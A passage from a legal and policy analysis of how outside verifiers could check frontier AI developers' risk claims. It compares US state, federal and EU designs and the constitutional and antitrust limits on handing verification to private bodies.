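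Anthropic has shared its own draft federal bill with members of Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review developers regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts plan doesn't mean it wants states to keep this role permanently.

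None of these bills is close to passing. Congress will have to start again with new bills in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. This improves the chances of a federal floor, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Experts appointed by the European Commission

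In all these American proposals, the developer hires the verifier. The clearest example of an outside verifier that works for the regulator is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it on its behalf. The experts must be competent and independent of every AI provider.

The Commission can use this power to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if a request for documents has not settled the question, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Act presumes that a model can pose systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

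The Commission can demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the experts' software query the model directly, or through other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

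The developer can't choose or dismiss these experts, though some of them might hope for a job in the industry. But Article 92 doesn't require regular evaluations, and the Commission needs to find and pay capable experts. Its powers to enforce these rules began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how often it will use them or how well they work.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides the more routine checks. Developers can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

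Before releasing a model that may pose systemic risks, signatories promise that qualified, independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, will evaluate it. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

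Signatories also promise to give suitable outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. None of the American texts is this explicit about safeguards. However, developers choose the evaluators and initially decide whether an exception applies. They must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from the outside evaluators, so the office has a chance to notice a weak test or a doubtful claim to an exception.

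If the developer with the 200 easy questions had signed the Code, outsiders should have tested its model's biological risks before the release in March 2028. A good evaluator would have found the danger in time for the developer to fix it. If the developer had hired a poor evaluator, or claimed that the model was similarly safe to an older model, its claim about the risks might still have reached the public unchallenged.

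The Commission could then appoint its own biosecurity experts, demand access to the model and have them ask it harder questions. If they got a dangerous answer, the Commission would receive it directly and could order the developer to act. But somebody would first have to suspect a problem. A scientist on the panel might alert the Commission after reading the developer's report, but a tidy report with a reassuring result might attract no attention. American states would have no right to see what the experts found.

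### The designs compared

The table leaves out Virginia, which has ordered only a study, the Utah bill, which has no known audit requirement, and Anthropic's private draft.

| Law or proposal | Who admits the verifier? | Who chooses it? | Who pays it? | What may it see? | Who receives its findings? | What legal effect do they have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Nobody; the firm needs "demonstrated competence" | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary; models unclear | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | None automatically; the Attorney General can sue over violations |
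| California laws of September 2026 | State registers auditors and designates IVOs | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Developer | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
| California recommendations of November 2026 | State licenses IVOs | Possibly the state | Apparently the developer | Enough of the model to test it from training onwards | State, without redactions | Test compliance with binding standards; could support a shutdown |
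| Massachusetts Senate bill | Nobody at first; the Attorney General sets standards and explores licences | Developer | Developer, unless other funding exists | Unredacted documents; evaluators also get the most capable models | Developer in full; public with redactions; state gets the redacted audit | None automatically; the state can't use evaluations to halt development |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | CAISI licenses IVOs | Developer | Presumably the developer | Sufficient company materials | CAISI; state attorneys general who opt in | IVOs can refer violations for enforcement |
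| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Nobody; the firm needs "demonstrated competence" | Developer | Developer | Materials, staff and systems reasonably necessary | Developer in full; federal officials, opted-in states and public at least with redactions | Can lead to fines for breaking the framework |
| FRONTIER Act: independent assessment | Commerce Department licenses IVOs | Developer | Presumably the developer, under federal rules | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Commerce Department and developer together; opted-in states; public with redactions | Developer must respond; can prompt an emergency order |
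| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | European Commission | Presumably the Commission | The model, through an API or other means, and source code | European Commission | Can lead to fines, required fixes or withdrawal of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; the developer applies the Code's criteria | Developer | Not specified | After release, the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards | Developer; the AI Office gets available reports | Help show compliance with the AI Act |

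## Legal limits on handing verification to private bodies

Several of the stronger proposals would let a verifier's findings lead to a fine, a suspension order or a shutdown. As private organisations gain this influence, states face harder legal questions about who may exercise public power, what a verifier may inspect and what a developer must say in public. The main court rulings concern other industries or other kinds of AI law, so how they apply to compulsory AI verification is still disputed.

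### Who makes the final decision

The US Constitution limits private delegation, the transfer of public decision-making power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and miners' representatives set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected to private businesses making rules for competitors whose interests might conflict with their own. It relied partly on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which the Fourteenth Amendment also imposes on states.

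Congress then rewrote the coal law so that private boards could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

The Supreme Court confirmed the distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services. A private non-profit forecasts how much money the programme needs, and the FCC uses the forecasts to set the charge. Under the FCC's rules, a forecast takes effect if the agency does nothing within 14 days, and the challengers argued that the agency approved the forecasts automatically. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, reasoning that the non-profit gave advice and the FCC kept the final decision. The dissenters objected mainly to how much power Congress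 had given the FCC itself.

Advice that an agency reviews also has practical advantages over a binding private decision. Officials answer to elected politicians and usually have to explain their decisions, which a developer can challenge in court. A verifier may face none of these checks, and it may have a client to please.

The law is less settled for private bodies that enforce rules. Congress created a private authority, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to police safety and doping in horse racing. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional because it could investigate and punish people before the FTC had any say. Two other appeals courts had upheld the statute. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. A state that let verifiers punish developers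 would face the same dispute.

State constitutions can limit delegation to private bodies more strictly than the federal one. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for a pest-control programme. The court set out eight questions for judging such delegations. Those questions give mixed results when applied to a verifier that a developer hires and that can block a model's release.

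| What a Texas court asks | How the verifier would probably fare |
|---|---|
| Does a state body meaningfully review its decisions? | Badly, if the law makes its decision final |
| Do the people affected have adequate representation? | Badly, since the public has no say in its decisions |
| Does it only make general rules, or also apply them to particular people? | Badly, because it judges one developer at a time |
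| Does it have a financial or personal interest that may conflict with its public role? | Badly, because the developer pays it |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | Well, because it can't |
| Is its power narrow in duration, extent and subject? | Well, if it has a short licence and looks only at catastrophic risk |
| Does it have special qualifications? | Well, if the state has accredited it |
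| Has the legislature given it sufficient standards? | Badly, if terms such as "expert-level" remain undefined |

If the verifier only reported its findings and an agency made the decision, the first answer would improve greatly and the conflict of interest would matter less.

The Texas test doesn't bind courts elsewhere. California's Supreme Court held in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968) that legislators must settle the fundamental policy questions themselves and provide safeguards against abuse of the power they delegate. California's test is easier to satisfy than Texas's. Even so, the November report's recommendation that the state set the standards is easier to defend than the option in Newsom's September order of letting a verifier judge whether the standards are adequate.

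The Illinois audit carries little risk of this kind. The auditor gives an opinion on compliance, but only a court can impose a penalty.

### Competitors who decide who may compete

Antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a state's own policies, even when they restrict competition. A private body can share this immunity only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how the body carries it out.

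*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) extended the supervision requirement to some official bodies. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, a service that dentists also sold. The Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

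Supervision counts only if someone who isn't a participant in the market reviews the substance of the board's decision and has the power to veto or change it. A power that nobody uses isn't enough. Three justices dissented, arguing that the board was a state agency and should be immune for that reason alone. They also warned that courts would struggle to decide how many market participants it takes to control a board.

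A state could create this problem by letting established verifiers run the body that accredits new ones, since they could keep out competitors by setting unnecessary conditions. It could also do so by putting engineers from large AI developers on a board that decides which models are safe enough to sell, where they could use safety rules to delay a start-up's product. Either body might have good reasons for its decisions, but without immunity it could have to defend them in an antitrust case.

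California's working groups, which will include engineers from competing AI companies, avoid most of this risk because they only advise the Government Operations Agency. The risk would increase if the agency adopted their proposals without examining them.

Private standard-setting can also break antitrust law. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards association's annual meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to give the scheme the antitrust immunity that protects political lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. An AI standards group should therefore have members with different interests and voting rules that prevent any group of companies from controlling it.

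If a body loses immunity, a challenger must still prove that it violated antitrust law. An accreditation body that rejects unqualified applicants for honest technical reasons would have a strong defence.

### Trade secrets that reach the state

The leading case on trade secrets, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), concerned health and safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had submitted to get permission to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets protected by state law are property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it takes them.

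The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. From late 1978, the law set out how the agency would use and disclose companies' data, so Monsanto couldn't claim a taking of data it submitted on those terms.

States can't always avoid paying by giving notice in advance. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins, the Court held that permission to sell ordinary produce isn't a special benefit for which the government may demand property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about safety information on hazardous substances. Developers could argue that an AI model is more like raisins, since people use it mostly for harmless work. A state could reply that it wants the information because a frontier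 model may help someone build a weapon. The state's argument seems stronger for test results on dangerous capabilities than for details of how the developer trained the model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has raised a takings claim against California's AB 2013. This law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on at least 12 topics. xAI argued that revealing its datasets' sources and sizes would be a "per se" taking, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. xAI's complaint was too general, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), because it didn't allege that the company's own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that a dataset could in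 principle be a trade secret, so xAI might do better with more specific evidence.

Showing a secret to a verifier or regulator in confidence is less risky than publishing it, because rivals never see it, but the state must be able to keep the secret. The Illinois General Assembly exempted confidential audit material from public-records requests. It also told officials to show reports on internal use only to staff who need to see them, though this instruction doesn't cover audit reports.

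California's frontier law exempts employees' disclosures and reports to the Office of Emergency Services, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. If California adopted the recommendation to send verifiers' unredacted findings to regulators, it would be wise to expressly exempt those findings too.

### Whether an on-site verifier conducts a state search

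California's proposal to place verifiers inside AI companies also raises a question under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches of business premises and records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for six months. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the owner must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, to review the demand. The review can be simple, and police who fear that a hotel will alter its register can guard it in the meantime.

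A private verifier can count as an agent of the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test some workers for drugs and alcohol and permitted them to test others. The US Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had strongly encouraged them and wanted to share the results. An AI verifier's position looks similar if developers must admit it and it must send its findings to officials.

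The state could reply that listed companies have long had to admit financial auditors, who are not expected to bring a warrant. This argument is strongest when the developer chooses and hires the verifier, as in Illinois. It is weaker if the state assigns the verifier and receives its full report, because these arrangements make verification more reliable but also make it look more like a state search.

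A search is still lawful if it is reasonable. Courts allow some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* the Supreme Court counted only four that it had recognised: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. A state could argue that frontier AI is dangerous enough to qualify. Developers could answer that the Court treated the exception as narrow, and that the first frontier AI law took effect only in January 2026.

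The state can get useful access without winning that argument. It could set the schedule and scope of routine inspections by law, and let a developer challenge a demand before any penalty applies. Surprise visits, which the French courts thought would have exposed the fraud at PIP, are also possible. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court required safety inspectors to get a warrant if an employer refused them entry. But it allowed them to get one without telling the employer first, and to base it on a neutral inspection plan instead of evidence of a particular violation.

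### Compelled statements about risk

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, such as facts that help a customer judge a product. The state must then show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't go much further than necessary. Courts can be more lenient still when a law only requires a company to disclose uncontroversial facts. For most other compelled speech, they apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and states usually lose.

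The most useful recent ruling is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which concerns two California laws on climate reporting. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, issued it on 9 November 2026. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

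The Ninth Circuit held that California can probably require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. These are facts about the company that matter to investors, so they count as commercial speech, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court also accepted studies finding that such reporting reduces emissions by about 7% to 8%.

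The Ninth Circuit held that California's requirement to report climate risks probably violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the reports require companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court thought California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly instead. It also rejected a duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, partly because companies would have to rely on estimates or other people's data.

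Judge Bennett, one of the three judges, would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Bennett argued that information doesn't become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. The ruling is preliminary and open to further review, and it doesn't bind federal courts in Illinois or New York.

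Under *Sanchez*, a state could probably require a developer to publish how its model scored on 200 biology questions and whether outside specialists reviewed the answers. Requiring the developer to estimate the chance that the model will contribute to a biological attack would be legally riskier, because that estimate is a prediction on a disputed subject.

The frontier laws contain both kinds of disclosure. Developers could argue that summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments resemble the climate-risk reports. A state could answer that the summaries concern the dangers of the developer's own product, that the developer sets its own thresholds, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. The state's argument seems stronger, but a court could still ask why the state didn't test the models or set a safety standard itself.

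A state could collect risk assessments in confidence, which reduces the harm to a developer but may not remove its free-speech claim. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't require online companies to write reports on how their services might harm children, even though the reports went only to the Attorney General, on request. A court could distinguish that case from one about testing a model's ability to help build weapons, because the California reports dealt with the effects of content on children.

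xAI's challenge to AB 2013 also includes a speech claim. Judge Bernal found that the training-data summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, PPC Land's article on the order notes, partly because the record didn't yet show whether the law went further than necessary.

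The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited recent rulings on drug prices and climate change. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if xAI persuades the court to apply strict scrutiny, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including those in Illinois and New York. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues against xAI in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), saying that AI companies control information that people need to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

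A duty to let a verifier inspect a model mainly regulates conduct, so it raises fewer free-speech problems than a duty to publish. Illinois combines the two duties by requiring developers to post their auditors' reports on their websites. A developer could object to publishing an auditor's opinion it disagrees with. The Massachusetts plan reduces this problem for evaluations because the evaluator publishes its own report.

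The ban on materially false statements is easier to defend, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. But a developer might argue that a statement about catastrophic risk is part of a public debate, where speech has more protection.

A state that justifies a law as a way to prevent deception needs evidence of that deception. In *Sanchez*, California argued that some companies misled the public about their environmental performance, but the court found that the record didn't support this as a reason for the law. Legislators considering AI verification should therefore document false or unsupported risk claims before they pass a law.

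### Regulating developers in other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts infer from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly bars states from favouring their own businesses over those from elsewhere.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made broader challenges harder. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, and it gets nearly all its pork from other states. Producers argued that California was in practice regulating farms elsewhere. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected any general rule against state laws with such effects. The justices divided over whether the producers could still win by showing that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits. The producers lost by five votes to four, but a majority thought that courts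 should keep this balancing test.

The frontier laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, so a claim of discrimination would probably fail. Developers could argue under the balancing test that different audits in several states would be expensive. The states could reply that an audit costs little compared with a large developer's revenue, and that a catastrophe could harm their own residents. *Ross* favours the states, though the balancing test leaves judges some room to disagree.

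However, *Ross* concerned goods sold in California. The Court distinguished an earlier case in which Illinois had directly regulated transactions between people with no connection to the state. The Illinois AI law's definitions of a frontier developer and a frontier model don't include any link to Illinois. A court could avoid the problem by assuming that legislators meant to cover only developers that do business there, but stating that limit in the law would be safer.

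A state that accepted audits only from in-state firms would also invite a legal challenge like the one in *C & A Carbone v. Clarkstown* (1994), in which the Supreme Court struck down a town's rule that sent all local waste to one private facility. The state could instead accredit verifiers from anywhere if they met the same standards, which would also help with the shortage of qualified ones.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

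In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, ordering the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast.

An executive order can direct federal officials to sue, but it can't override a state law by itself. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. The task force must therefore persuade a court that a state law conflicts with one of these. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its preemption clause would give the task force a much stronger argument.

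In July 2026 the FTC's commissioners voted two to none to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement argues that laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act are preempted to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

As the FTC says, a state law must give way if it conflicts with a federal statute, but courts decide whether there is a conflict, and the FTC's policy statement doesn't bind them. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its drug-labelling decisions preempted state lawsuits. The FTC's theory also seems to fit the frontier laws poorly, since federal law already bans deceptive business practices and these laws forbid developers to mislead the public about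 catastrophic risk.

Federal pressure can matter without a court judgment, as it did in Colorado. In April 2026, xAI sued over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, which required developers to publish how they managed the risk of discrimination and to report cases of it to the state. The company argued that the law forced it to adopt Colorado's view of discrimination, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*.

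The Justice Department then joined the case. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026) says this appears to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department objected partly because the law exempted AI systems used to increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered whether to block it. In May, before any court had ruled on either lawsuit, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The lawsuits may have influenced the rewrite, but some people in Colorado already wanted to change the law.

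Courts had decided few challenges to state AI laws by the end of November 2026, and the results were mixed:

- In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*. One violated the First Amendment, and the other conflicted with a federal statute that protects online platforms.
- In March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's training-data law.
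- In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge didn't consider whether the law was constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

None of these cases tested a duty to verify risk claims. The Minnesota and AB 2013 rulings were only about whether to block the laws temporarily, so the states could still lose both cases.

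### Designs that reduce the legal risk

A state can avoid many of these problems through careful drafting. Keeping the final decision with officials will probably cost the most, because it requires technical staff.

| Design feature | Legal reason |
|---|---|
| The state sets the safety standard, the verifier tests against it, and an official makes any binding decision | *Carter Coal* and *Consumers' Research* distinguish private rule-making from advice that an agency can reject |
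| The law limits the verifier's task and gives it clear criteria | *Texas Boll Weevil* and *Kugler* require standards or safeguards for delegated power |
| Officials with no stake in AI or auditing accredit verifiers and review the substance of any private recommendation | *North Carolina Dental* requires active supervision when market participants are in control |
| The law explains in advance what the state may read, share and publish, and exempts confidential audit material from public-records requests | *Monsanto* protects companies that submitted secrets under a promise of confidentiality |
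| Routine access has a fixed scope, developers can seek quick review before a penalty, and inspectors get warrants for contested surprise visits | *Patel* and *Barlow's* require checks on inspectors' discretion |
| Developers publish facts about their tests and results, and evaluators publish their own opinions | *Sanchez* treats facts about a company's operations more favourably than compelled predictions |
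| Legislators collect evidence of misleading risk claims and explain why voluntary disclosure isn't enough | *Sanchez* rejected state interests that lacked evidence and favoured less restrictive alternatives |
| Duties apply to developers that offer models in the state, and verifiers from any state can qualify | *Ross* protects even-handed rules for local sales, and *Carbone* forbids favouring a local business |
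| The law makes clear that its other duties survive if a court strikes one down | After *Sanchez*, a lower court must decide whether the valid parts of SB 253 can stand alone |
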